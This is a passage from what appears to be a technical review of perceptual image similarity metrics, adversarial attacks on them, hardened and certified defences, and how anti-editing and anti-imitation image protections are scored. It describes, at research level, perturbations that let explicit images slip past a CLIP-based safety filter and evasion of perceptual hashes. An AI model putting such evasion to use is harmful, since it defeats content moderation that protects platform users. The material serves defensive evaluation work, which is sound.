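Croce and colleagues also lowered distances between real photographs. They built a filter that gives an upload the label of the most similar image in a pool of 1,500 labelled examples. The attacker starts with an explicit image and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 to bring the image's embedding closer to those of 16 harmless images. The attacker knows the metric but not the images in the pool.

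Without the attack, the filter labelled 0.2% of the explicit images as safe with either CLIP or DreamSim. With the attack, it labelled 89.0% as safe with CLIP and 84.0% with DreamSim, although a person would easily tell the explicit images from the harmless ones. The attack made harmless images the nearest match, but the test does not show whether they were close enough to pass a distance limit.

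#### Maximum differentiation competition

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed a way to look for such errors systematically. It takes an original x and two measures, D₁ and D₂, and searches for images y that solve

maximise or minimise D₂(x, y) over y, subject to D₁(x, y) = c

The two images are equally far from the original according to D₁ and as different as possible according to D₂. People then compare them. If one looks much worse, D₁ fails to measure a visible difference. If they look equally good, D₂ gives too much weight to an unimportant difference. The test is then repeated with D₁ and D₂ swapped, so that each measure can be used to find the other's errors.

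Wang and Simoncelli demonstrate the method with mean squared error and SSIM, using image pairs with the same mean squared error but the highest and lowest SSIM the search can find. In their slides, Wang and Simoncelli (2005) explain that optimised images give each measure the greatest opportunity to fail, so a few comparisons can reveal its weaknesses. The slides include results from only five viewers and list a full experiment as future work.

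Someone who limits LPIPS to 0.05 could use LPIPS as D₁ and SSIM as D₂. The image with the lowest SSIM at that distance suggests how bad a picture the limit can admit. It may not be the worst one, because LPIPS and SSIM could miss the same flaw, so it makes sense to repeat the search with a colour measure. The plenoptic software library has an implementation, described in its *MAD Competition Usage*.

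An easier variant selects image pairs from an existing collection instead of creating them. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma and colleagues compared 16 quality measures this way, using 94,880 distorted images made from 4,744 photographs. This works well for comparing measures on ordinary distortions, but an existing collection will not contain images optimised to fool the measure under test.

### Averaging over random transformations

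The simplest way to harden LPIPS leaves its network unchanged. *E-LPIPS* (2019) applies the same random transformation T to both images, computes LPIPS, and averages over many transformations:

E-LPIPS(x, y) = average over T of LPIPS(T(x), T(y))

Each transformation shifts the pictures by up to seven pixels, may flip them or swap their axes, shuffles the colour channels and multiplies each channel by a random factor between 0.2 and 1. About 35% of the transformations also shrink the pictures by a whole-number factor from 2 to 8. A perturbation tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels may lose its effect when the pixels move, but a real difference between the images should remain.

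An attacker can adapt by averaging the gradient over random transformations too. The *E-LPIPS* experiments include this attack, called Expectation over Transformations. In the *R-LPIPS* paper, Ghazanfari and colleagues still doubt the *E-LPIPS* defence, because similar averaging has failed to protect classifiers.

Ghildyal and Liu's transfer tests give mixed results for E-LPIPS. They attacked AlexNet LPIPS, so the tests measure only how well E-LPIPS resists perturbations made for another metric. VGG LPIPS is the natural comparison because E-LPIPS also uses VGG.

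| Perturbation | Rankings flipped, VGG LPIPS | Rankings flipped, E-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Small movements of pixels | 6% | 21% |
| Movements and 20 steps of PGD | 43% | 33% |
| 20 steps of PGD, PieAPP images | 11.4% | 1.4% |

Averaging helped against the perturbations that included PGD, but E-LPIPS was much more vulnerable to small movements of pixels. On unattacked images, E-LPIPS was at least as accurate as VGG LPIPS. It ranked 2,442 of the 2,726 BAPPS triplets correctly, compared with 2,317 for VGG LPIPS, and both ranked 554 of the 635 PieAPP triplets correctly.

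The main drawback is the extra computation. Averaging over 100 transformations takes 100 times as many runs of the network, which matters in an optimisation loop because the score is recomputed at every step. Because the transformations are random, the score also varies slightly between calculations, so an image close to the limit may pass once and fail the next time. Using the same transformations every time removes this variation but lets the attacker optimise against them.

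### Training a metric on attacked images

Adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to harden classifiers, can also harden a metric. Ghazanfari and colleagues built R-LPIPS by learning the LPIPS channel weights from human choices as before, but perturbing one of the two distorted versions so as to make the predicted choice as wrong as possible:

minimise over w and θ the largest value of loss(g(d_w(x, x₀ + δ), d_w(x, x₁)), h) over all δ within the budget

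Here d_w is the distance with channel weights w, h is the human vote, and g is the small network with parameters θ that turns the two distances into a prediction. The worst perturbation raises the distance of x₀ if people chose x₀ and lowers it if they chose x₁. The training therefore covers both directions of attack, but only for small perturbations of BAPPS patches.

R-LPIPS loses little accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On traditional distortions such as blur and noise, its 2AFC score is 70.9%, against 74.6% for LPIPS, and on the other five groups of distortions the scores differ by less than half a point. Its advantage under attack is modest. When PGD perturbed one of the two versions being compared by up to 8/255, the score on distortions made by neural networks was 75.2% for R-LPIPS and 70.0% for LPIPS. On colourised photographs, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS.

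A stronger attack largely defeats R-LPIPS. Croce and colleagues perturbed the reference image by only 4/255, using 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy on BAPPS fell from 72.8% to 7.0%. This test is harder than the original one because perturbing the reference affects both distances, but a metric with such low accuracy under attack isn't robust in practice.

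A distance limit chosen for LPIPS may permit larger changes when used with R-LPIPS, because R-LPIPS assigns much smaller distances to many perturbations. Ghazanfari and colleagues repeated the perceptual attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues with R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS and kept the limit at 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier trained to resist such attacks fell from 9.8% under LPA to 0.2% under the R-LPIPS version. They conclude that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, but the looser limit could also explain the drop. Anyone who replaces a metric with a hardened version has to set the limit again, preferably by showing people images with distances near the new limit.

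#### Robust CLIP encoders

Croce and colleagues retrained the CLIP image encoder itself. Their main method, FARE, minimises the largest value of

‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

where φ_orig is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image almost the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean image. This needs no human judgements of similarity. The researchers then tuned some of the encoders on NIGHTS.

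The table gives their results in per cent. The L-infinity attacks had a budget of 4/255 and the L2 attack a budget of 3. LipSim is a metric with a mathematical guarantee, and its figures are for the version that did best under attack.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, L-infinity | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS | BAPPS, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
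| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images, but here it raised CLIP's agreement with people on both collections. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses details that carry little meaning and favours features related to the picture's content. However, the robust encoders are less accurate at classifying ordinary images, and after tuning on NIGHTS, the explicit-image filter recognised only 78.4% of harmless pictures, down from 88.6%.

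Robust CLIP also makes it harder to lower distances. In the attack on the filter, 18.6% of the explicit images passed as safe with robust CLIP, compared with 89.0% with ordinary CLIP. Adjusting a grey image to match a photograph's embedding produced a recognisable picture with the robust encoder instead of noise. This agrees with Feather and colleagues' study of metamers, in which adversarial training improved recognition more than any other strategy but did not eliminate the gap between networks and people.

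The results are much weaker on BAPPS, where even the tuned encoder was right on only 30.2% of the attacked triplets. The distortions in BAPPS resemble protective perturbations more closely than the pose and layout changes in NIGHTS do. Robust CLIP is therefore more convincing for measuring whether two pictures show similar things than for limiting visible grain.

#### How strong the attack has to be

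A metric can look robust if it is tested only against a weak attack. The *LipSim* paper reports that its metric's accuracy on NIGHTS is 75.3% under PGD and 15.2% under APGD, both with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. DreamSim scores 52.7% under one attack with an L2 budget of 2.0 and 0.9% under another.

To check their attack, Croce and colleagues confirmed that a large enough budget brought accuracy down to zero, that more steps made little difference, and that an attack without gradients did no better. If accuracy had stayed high at a huge budget, the attack would have been flawed, since an attacker with enough freedom can replace the image entirely.

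### Certificates from Lipschitz networks

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. One way to obtain it is to build the metric from a network whose output can never move farther than its input. Such a function f is called 1-Lipschitz:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂ ≤ ‖a − b‖₂ for all images a and b

Let the distance between two images be d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂. Suppose x is the original portrait, y is a visibly damaged copy, and the attacker adds a further change δ to y to make it score closer. The triangle inequality gives

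d(x, y) ≤ d(x, y + δ) + ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖₂

The last term is at most ‖δ‖₂, so

d(x, y + δ) ≥ d(x, y) − ‖δ‖₂

If the damaged copy starts at a distance of 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, any attack needs an L2 change of at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to bring it within the limit.

An L2 distance of 0.3 is tiny for a photograph. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the common L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits an L2 distance of about 12.2, roughly 40 times as much. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.3 changes each colour value by about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. For perturbations of ordinary size, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because a distance can't be negative.

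#### Why a certificate does not make a metric accurate

A useless metric can satisfy the same guarantee. If f gives the same output for every image, then ‖f(a) − f(b)‖₂ is always 0, which never exceeds ‖a − b‖₂, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The distance between a portrait and a black square is 0, and every image passes any distance limit. The certificate is still correct, since no perturbation can change these distances, but the distances contain no information about how similar two images are.

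The function f(x) = x is also 1-Lipschitz, and it turns the distance into ordinary L2, with all the faults that viewing studies have found. Dividing any 1-Lipschitz f by 100 preserves the guarantee but makes all distances 100 times smaller, so a limit of 0.2 allows far more perturbation. The certificate limits how much an attack can change a distance. The damaged portrait's initial score of 0.5 depends on the metric's accuracy, which only comparison with human judgement can establish.

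#### What LipSim achieves

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. They trained it on ImageNet to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS. LipSim scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the cosine distance. This distance is also 1-Lipschitz, so changing one image by δ alters the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂.

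For a triplet, the certificate gives the smallest change to the reference that could reverse the ranking:

R = [d(x, farther version) − d(x, closer version)] / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

If the two distances differ by 0.1 and the embeddings of the two versions are 0.5 apart, no change with an L2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the ranking.

One version of LipSim agrees with people on 82.9% of the unattacked NIGHTS triplets, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. It provably stays correct on 66.4% of the triplets under perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 36/255, on 44.9% at up to 72/255 and on 23.5% at up to 108/255. Training for a smaller gap between the distances raises accuracy on unattacked triplets to 85.6% but lowers the certified figure at 108/255 to 11.2%. LipSim is also less accurate than DreamSim at classifying photographs by their most similar neighbours, with 85.3% correct compared with 99.0%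 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The largest of these certified distances is 108/255, or about 0.42. Saving a 224 by 224 colour image with 8-bit values typically changes it by an L2 distance of about 0.44 through rounding, so the certificates don't cover even that change. Better training can't extend this kind of guarantee to a distance of 12.2, because two embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

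LipSim resists stronger attacks better than its certificates guarantee. In the researchers' tests, it agreed with people on 72.2% of triplets at an L2 budget of 2.0, where DreamSim scored 0.9%. But that result depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues also found robust CLIP more accurate than LipSim on NIGHTS, both with and without attacks.

### Certified perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash reduces an image to a compact code that should change little when the image is compressed, resized or cropped. Platforms compare the code of an upload with stored codes and report a match if the distance to any of them is small enough. An attacker can alter a known picture to increase this distance until it no longer matches (evasion), or alter an unrelated picture to reduce the distance until it does (collision).

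*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, which protects an existing hash without retraining it. When someone uploads an image, DualShield adds random noise to the upload and the stored reference, then compares the two using the original hash. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the more frequent answer. This method is called randomized smoothing.

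If the answer is "match", the certificate covers every change to the upload with an L2 distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious lower estimate of how often the noisy comparisons match. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.885, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.2, and the certified distance is 0.3.

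Randomized smoothing is easier to apply to a match decision than to a distance, because a match decision has only two possible answers. *LipSim* notes that earlier attempts to certify perceptual distances this way gave very loose guarantees, partly because those distances generally violate the triangle inequality.

DualShield also adds a faint perturbation to the picture before its owner publishes it. The perturbation moves ordinary variants of the picture farther inside the matching region while keeping unrelated images outside. An attacker who downloads the published version therefore starts from a picture that is harder to disguise. The perturbation presumably does little for pictures that are already public, since an attacker can start from an older copy.

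Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes on three image collections. DualShield reduced the average success rate of white-box evasion attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box attacks from 20.6% to 1.3%. The white-box attackers knew about the defence. The certified L2 distance was about 0.3 for all the hashes, again far below the size of a typical perturbation. The measured success rates are therefore a better guide to practical protection than the certificate.

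The repeated comparisons take more computation, and some of the hashes became less reliable under ordinary changes such as cropping or rotation, which the certificate does not cover. An earlier approach, CertPHash, trains a hash to be robust and then verifies its robustness mathematically. Sun and colleagues point out that this requires a new hash model, so a platform cannot apply it to the one it already uses.

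DualShield certifies only against evasion. Sun and colleagues found that unrelated images still rarely matched, but they did not test attackers who deliberately create collisions. A platform that used such a hash to check closeness would therefore be guaranteed that a slightly altered copy still matches, but not that a visibly different picture is rejected.

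## Judging protection against image editing and imitation

A perturbation that stays within its budget must also stop the edit. Most papers test this by editing the clean image and the protected one with the same prompt and seed, then comparing the outputs. The seed is the number that fixes the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The protection passes if the two outputs have a low PSNR or SSIM, or a high LPIPS. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats a large deviation from the edit of the original as a sign of success, and rates its method, DANP, on five such scores.

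An editor given the same input and seed produces the same output, so if it edits the original and protected images with one seed, any difference between the results comes from the perturbation. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs outputs this way to isolate the perturbation's effect. The comparison measures how far the perturbation moved the output from one particular edit, but the new output may still be a good edit.

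### Why a changed output can still be a successful edit

Dong and colleagues report output distances for the earlier example, the prompt "make her a witch". They protected the portrait with either the version of PhotoGuard that targets the final picture or Semantic Attack, which disturbs the editor's attention to the words of the prompt. Compared with the edit of the unprotected portrait, the PhotoGuard result had a PSNR of 14.50 dB, a typical difference of 48 steps per pixel value, and the Semantic Attack result had a PSNR of 21.32 dB, a typical difference of 22 steps. By PSNR, PhotoGuard disrupted the edit far more, and LPIPS was high for both, but neither protection stopped the edit.

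The DANP paper contains a similar case. With the prompt "make the clouds into a storm", most of the older protections led to pictures that looked unlike the reference edit but still showed stormy weather and the original boat. Most of these pictures would have satisfied someone who wanted a storm over that boat.

Output distances can also make a good protection look bad. Suppose the prompt asks for a pair of glasses and the protection works perfectly, so the editor returns the portrait unchanged. The edit of the clean portrait differs from this output only by the glasses, so the LPIPS between the two may be very low. A weaker protection that lets the editor add the glasses but makes it change the wall behind the sitter gets a higher score. The distance therefore depends on the size of the requested change, and a test of dramatic prompts will produce larger distances than a test of small retouches.

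### A noise floor from two seeds

An output distance needs a baseline, and the natural one is the distance between two edits of the clean image that differ only in their seeds. With f(x, c, s) for the editor's output from image x, prompt c and seed s,

noise floor = average of LPIPS(f(x, c, s₁), f(x, c, s₂))

protected distance = average of LPIPS(f(x, c, s₁), f(x + δ, c, s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ always differ. Five seeds give ten pairs of clean edits for the floor and twenty mixed pairs for the protected distance. Using different seeds in both lines keeps the comparison fair. Two outputs from the same seed often share a layout, so the usual same-seed distance could fall below the floor even when the protection has some effect.

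If the floor for a prompt is 0.45 and the protected distance is 0.46, the perturbation has changed the output barely more than a second attempt at the edit would, so the pass is meaningless. If the protected distance is 0.65, the outputs have left their usual range, but this doesn't confirm that the protection worked. Somebody has to check whether the outputs still follow the prompt, and they may well do so. For example, if every clean edit showed witch make-up and every protected edit showed a pointed hat, the protected distance would exceed the floor even though all the edits succeeded.

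In a related control, Gu and colleagues replace the optimised perturbation with a random one under the same budget. On Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), random perturbations produced an LPIPS of 0.280 between the two outputs. The encoder version of PhotoGuard reached 0.325 and another tool, EditShield, 0.318, so on this editor optimisation added little distance beyond that from random noise. On InstructPix2Pix, an older editor that follows written instructions, random perturbations gave 0.195 and PhotoGuard 0.559. An LPIPS of about 0.3 is therefore near the random baseline on SD3 but well above it on InstructPix2Pix.

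A floor would also help explain a result in the DANP paper. On the editor HQ-Edit, every protection scored an LPIPS above 0.60, and above 0.65 with prompts that the optimiser had not seen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HQ-Edit may be inherently easier to disrupt, but its outputs could also vary widely from one run to the next whatever image it receives. EditShield's result would fit this second explanation. It changes pixel values by only 1.2 steps on average (a PSNR of 46.5 dB), yet it scored 0.667 on the unseen prompts, higher than five of the seven other methods. At least four of those five change the image by around four to five steps. Comparing two edits of each clean image would show how much of the distance comes from the editor itself.

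### Counting the edits that fail

Dong and colleagues drop the reference edit altogether. Their immunization success rate (ISR) is the share of edits that miss the instruction or come out too badly spoiled to use. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge every output on both points:

ISR = edits that both models judge to have failed / all attempted edits

If only one model labels the edit a failure, the protection doesn't count as a success. Dong and colleagues call the result a lower bound on effectiveness. The count is conservative, but it isn't a true lower bound because two models from the same family can make the same mistake.

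To validate the score, three people judged 150 of the outputs by the same rules. They agreed with one another on the final verdict 76% of the time, the two models agreed with each other 74% of the time, and people agreed with the models 74% of the time. On these figures, a model is nearly as good a judge as another person, but 76% is not a high standard. Two judges who each called two thirds of the edits failures at random would still agree on 56% of them (4/9 + 1/9). The people agreed less often on whether a picture was too badly spoiled to use (79%) than on whether the edit had missed the instruction (84%).

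Requiring both judges to call a case a failure also lowers the ISR. When two judges disagree on 26% of cases, the share that both call failures is 13 points below the average of their separate shares. An ISR from two judges therefore can't be compared directly with a failure rate from one.

The results on HQ-Edit show how much an output distance can miss. Dong and colleagues tried five new prompts on each of 100 protected images, with these averages:

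| Protection | LPIPS between outputs | ISR |
|---|---|---|
| EditShield | 0.631 | 45% |
| Mist | 0.639 | 59% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 0.643 | 62% |
| ACE | 0.643 | 58% |
| PhotoGuard, final-picture version | 0.645 | 51% |
| SDS | 0.646 | 69% |
| Semantic Attack | 0.649 | 52% |
| SIFM | 0.660 | 71% |

LPIPS stays between 0.63 and 0.66 while ISR ranges from 45% to 71%. Semantic Attack has a slightly higher LPIPS than SDS, but the share of edits it stopped is 17 percentage points lower. With 500 edits per method, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The paper's other example is weaker because it rests on a difference of four edits. On InstructPix2Pix, Mist has a higher LPIPS than ACE but a lower ISR (64% against 68%), and that test used one prompt for each of the 100 images.

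LPIPS is still somewhat informative here. SIFM, the method Dong and colleagues propose, ranks first on both scores, and EditShield ranks last on both. The rank correlation between the scores is about 0.48 in this table and 0.62 in the equivalent table for InstructPix2Pix. With only eight methods, these figures are rough, but they suggest that output distance can separate a strong protection from a very weak one but is a poor guide to the order of those in between.

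#### What an ISR is missing

Editors also fail on unprotected images, but the main comparisons by Dong and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues have no row for these. *Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) does include one. A model accepted only 81.4% of the edits of unprotected images, so about 19% failed without any protection. The ISR figures come from different editors and rules, but they presumably also include edits that would have failed anyway. EditShield has an ISR of 26% on SD3 with new prompts. If 19% of all the edits would have failed without protection, EditShield stopped only about 9% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, since (0.26 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.09.

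The same gap makes some of the figures in *SPIN* hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues found that the encoder version of PhotoGuard had an ISR of 58% on SD3 with each image's original instruction and 67% with five new ones. This version doesn't use an instruction to compute the perturbation, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on new ones. The most likely explanation is that the new instructions were harder for SD3 to follow. Results for unprotected images would have shown whether this was so.

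ISR values also aren't comparable across papers. On InstructPix2Pix with new prompts, EditShield's ISR is 36% according to Dong and colleagues and 79% according to Gu and colleagues. The output distances in the two tests are almost the same (LPIPS 0.370 and 0.383), so a stronger perturbation probably doesn't explain the gap. The images, instructions and judges all differed. Gu and colleagues used two other models as judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, and published the question they gave them. In it, they say that the second picture comes from a "protected/immunized version" of the first and ask for only a yes or no on each point. A model told that a picture was protected may be more likely to see a failure in it, as a human rater might. Leaving out that phrase and mixing in edits of unprotected images would remove the hint and supply the missing baseline.

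### Whether protection can help the editor

Tang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation may lead the editor to follow the prompt more closely, which would leave the owner worse off than with no protection.

The main test used PhotoGuard and Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photographs. A language model wrote two new versions of each caption, one close to the original and one far from it. For a photograph of a young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close version asked for a young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the far version asked for something like two cats on a couch. Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited each photograph and its protected copy with both prompts and five seeds.

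To measure how well an output matched its prompt, Tang and colleagues used CLIP-S, often called the CLIP score, which compares CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text:

CLIP-S = 2.5 · max(cos(image, text), 0)

They also used PAC-S++, a variant trained with extra generated examples. The table gives the share of photographs for which the edit of the protected copy matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the original.

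| Score | Close prompt | Far prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| PAC-S++ | 61.8% | 67.8% |

If the perturbation had no effect on prompt alignment, the score would rise for about half of the photographs and fall for the other half, so a share of 54% is close to what we would expect with no effect. With some 8,000 photographs, the difference is probably not due to chance, but tiny and large rises count equally in the share, so it can't show whether the perturbation helped by a meaningful amount. The average change was positive in every setting, which supports the claim that the perturbation helps alignment rather than harming it. If PhotoGuard had reliably kept the editor from following the prompt, the score would have risen for far fewer than half of the photographs, so the result is strong evidence that it did not.

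CLIP scores can also miss the requested edit. Dong and colleagues show a case in which CLIP scores an unedited photograph as a better match for the description of a person wearing a crown than a correctly edited picture with the crown. CLIP seems to respond more to a picture's general subject than to one added object. A score that did not reflect the requested detail would also produce shares near half, whether or not the protection had stopped the edit. Tang and colleagues checked that their scores identify artistic styles by applying them to pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from style prompts alone. That check is partly circular, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP encoder to process its prompts.

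They attribute the improvement to how the editor removes noise from the encoded photograph, replacing noisy areas with new content that follows the prompt. A perturbation leaves the encoded photograph noisier at every step, so the prompt has more influence on what appears. To test this, they replaced the PhotoGuard perturbation with random noise (standard deviation of 5 steps), and the match with the prompt again rose on average in every setting. This fits their explanation and means that the optimised pattern wasn't necessary for the effect.

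An edit that follows the prompt more closely does not necessarily help the person who made it. Someone who edits a photograph of a particular girl usually wants that girl in the result. If the result is a picture of two cats instead, the prompt alone could have produced it. The far prompts gave higher shares, but edits that lose the original image would also raise those shares, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the shares from the close prompts.

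Abdel Magid and colleagues tested DeContext, a protection that reduces the editor's attention to the photograph, on the editor FLUX.1 Kontext. When a set of face portraits was protected, the editor often produced the requested scene with a different person in it. The outputs' average PickScore, another measure of how well an image fits a text, rose from 21.05 to 21.84 after protection. The share of successful edits nevertheless fell from 82% to 21%, because the judge also required edits to preserve the sitter's identity. A face-recognition score for the similarity between the original and edited faces fell from 0.91 to 0.35.

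The claim has more support when the prompt asks for a new style. When Tang and colleagues asked for styles such as Cubism and Surrealism, photographs protected by PhotoGuard matched the style at least as well as the originals in 78% of cases by CLIP-S and 68% by PAC-S++. In their examples, the style is visibly stronger. For artworks protected by Glaze and Mist, the shares were only 54% to 57%. The Glaze figures also have little bearing on its purpose, which is to stop a model from learning the artist's own style, because the test changed protected paintings to unrelated styles.

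### Scores for imitation by fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a generator on an artist's paintings or a person's photographs can then request any number of new pictures. None of these pictures corresponds to a particular original, so researchers have no natural pair of images to compare. They mostly compare whole collections or rate each new picture by itself.

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) tested eight protections in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*. For each of 50 people from the face collection VGGFace2 and 50 groups of artworks from WikiArt, they fine-tuned a generator on four protected images using DreamBooth, a method that needs only a few pictures of its subject. They then scored the pictures the generator produced.

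#### FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It passes every image through the classifier Inception V3, records the responses near the end of the network, and describes each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those responses:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single response, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so collections with means of 5 and 7 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 have a distance of 4 + 1 = 5. Two collections with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0. Anyone protecting images from imitation wants a high FID, the opposite of what developers of generators want.

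On VGGFace2, FID was 199.9 after fine-tuning on unprotected photographs and between 328.9 and 381.3 after fine-tuning on protected ones. All eight protections made the generated pictures, taken as a set, less like real photographs of the subject. Even the unprotected score is high. Small collections inflate FID, and each person in the study had only four clean reference photographs, so the scores for protected photographs are hard to interpret without the unprotected baseline.

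FID rises whether the faces dissolve into noise, are sharp portraits of a stranger, or show a recognisable person in front of unusual backgrounds, so the score alone can't distinguish these outcomes. The owner would consider only the last a failure of the protection. Because FID is computed over a whole collection, it can also be high when a few imitations are excellent and the rest are bad, and an imitator who can generate a hundred pictures may need only one good one.

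#### CLIP score

The CLIP score measures how well a generated picture matches its text, but it can miss small details, as the crown example shows. When used to judge imitation, it can show that the generator still produces portraits, but not whether they show the protected person. DreamBooth ties the new person to a rare word with no established meaning, and the prompt for a photograph then uses that word followed by "person". CLIP was never trained to link the word to that person's face, so a sharp portrait of anyone will match the prompt about equally well.

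#### BRISQUE

BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator) rates the quality of a single picture without a reference image. It subtracts the local average from each pixel value and divides by the local contrast. In undistorted photographs, the resulting values follow a regular distribution, which noise, blur and compression disturb in characteristic ways. A model trained on people's ratings of distorted photographs converts the shape of this distribution into a score, where lower is better. BRISQUE does not check who or what the picture shows, so a flawless portrait of the wrong person gets a good score. It may also be less reliable for paintings and diffusion-model artefacts, because neither resembles the distorted photographs it was trained on.

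These measures can contradict one another, as they do in the VGGFace2 results. The table below includes LIQE, a newer quality measure based on a vision-language model, and higher LIQE values mean better quality.

| Training photographs | FID | BRISQUE | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 199.9 | 9.8 | 2.92 |
| FSGM | 328.9 | −3.2 | 1.03 |
| AdvDM | 344.2 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| ASPL | 356.4 | 6.2 | 1.02 |
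| SimAC | 362.5 | 12.8 | 1.05 |
| PhotoGuard | 362.6 | 19.9 | 1.99 |
| SDS | 374.7 | 18.0 | 1.81 |
| Mist | 379.1 | 16.9 | 1.76 |
| MetaCloak | 381.3 | 10.5 | 1.19 |

According to BRISQUE, three of the protections improved the output pictures, and FSGM improved them most. According to LIQE, those three did the most damage. The two metrics' rankings of the eight protections by damage to the output have a correlation of about −0.90. Depending on which metric a researcher reports, PhotoGuard is either the strongest of the eight or the weakest. The metrics possibly disagree because some perturbations make the generator cover its pictures with fine texture, which BRISQUE may score as if it were the detail of a sharp photograph. Looking at a sample of the pictures would settle which metric is more accurate.

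Ye and colleagues also report the PSNR of the generated portraits, which is 9.2 dB after training on unprotected photographs and 8.2 to 8.9 dB after training on protected ones. PSNR is not useful in this test because even the best imitations are new pictures with a new pose and background, so they differ from real photographs by nearly 90 steps per pixel value.

#### How the Glaze study scored success

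Shan and colleagues relied mainly on the judgement of artists. Participants saw an artist's real works next to imitations from a model fine-tuned on protected copies and rated how well the model had captured the style. The protection succeeded to the extent that they considered the imitation a failure. For a second, automatic score, the researchers used CLIP to classify the imitations by artistic genre and counted how often the result did not match the artist's own genre.

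The artists' ratings directly assess whether the tool achieves its purpose, and artists notice brushwork and composition that an ordinary viewer might miss. But the ratings are opinions from people with a personal stake in the problem. The genre score is easy to compute and repeatable but coarse. If a model reproduces an Impressionist's palette and brushwork in a picture that CLIP classifies as another genre, the protection would be scored as a success. If it produces a generic Impressionist landscape that looks nothing like the artist's work, the protection would be scored as a failure. FID and BRISQUE would not be good replacements because they don't measure whose style a picture is in.

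### Distances and success counts in 2026

Researchers who accept the case against output distances still commonly use them. Gu and colleagues report ISR, but they also report five distances or similarities between outputs, and they used only such measures in the comparisons that guided the design of their method, SPIN.

A distance is useful because it takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, while a language model's verdict may change when its developer updates the model. A distance also registers small improvements that a count of yes-or-no verdicts would need many more edits to detect, and it has gradients, so an optimiser can use it. SPIN estimates the final edit from an early stage of the diffusion process and pushes several such estimates away from the clean edit, so comparing final outputs is a reasonable test of whether that step worked.

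However, SPIN optimises much the same quantity that the scores later measure. Gu and colleagues report that SPIN beats every other method on all six measures, but five of the six compare the same pairs of outputs, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent measures would be. Only ISR takes the instruction into account. SPIN's ISR for new instructions is 85% on SD3 and 91% on InstructPix2Pix, which supports the claim. ISR also shows why the distances aren't enough. With the original instructions on SD3, Mist and AdvDM have similar LPIPS scores (0.525 and 0.539) but very different ISRs (56% and 84%). With new instructions, their ISRs are 66% and 68%. This change suggests that ISR is sensitive to the choice of instructions, so a paper should report it for more than one set.

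Abdel Magid and colleagues count successful edits because their protection leads the editor to copy the photograph instead of changing it. When the requested edit is small, a faithful copy is close to the edited image, so any output distance would make the protection look like a failure. They used 50 images with 15 edits each, and gave the model Qwen3-VL the original, the output, the instruction and a description of the intended result. It accepted an edit only if the requested change was there, the person's identity and unrelated content were preserved, and there were no major artefacts. The protection reduced the share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0% on average across two editors and two image collections, while DeContext reduced it to 43.0%.

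The count also revealed a weakness that didn't show in the other scores. On full-body photographs edited with FIBO Edit, the new protection had the best PickScore and the lowest similarity between faces, but 56.4% of the edits still succeeded, compared with 47.6% for an alternative called Diff-PGD. All these counts depend on one model's verdicts, and the paper reports no check of them against human raters, whereas Dong and colleagues showed how often their judges agreed with people.

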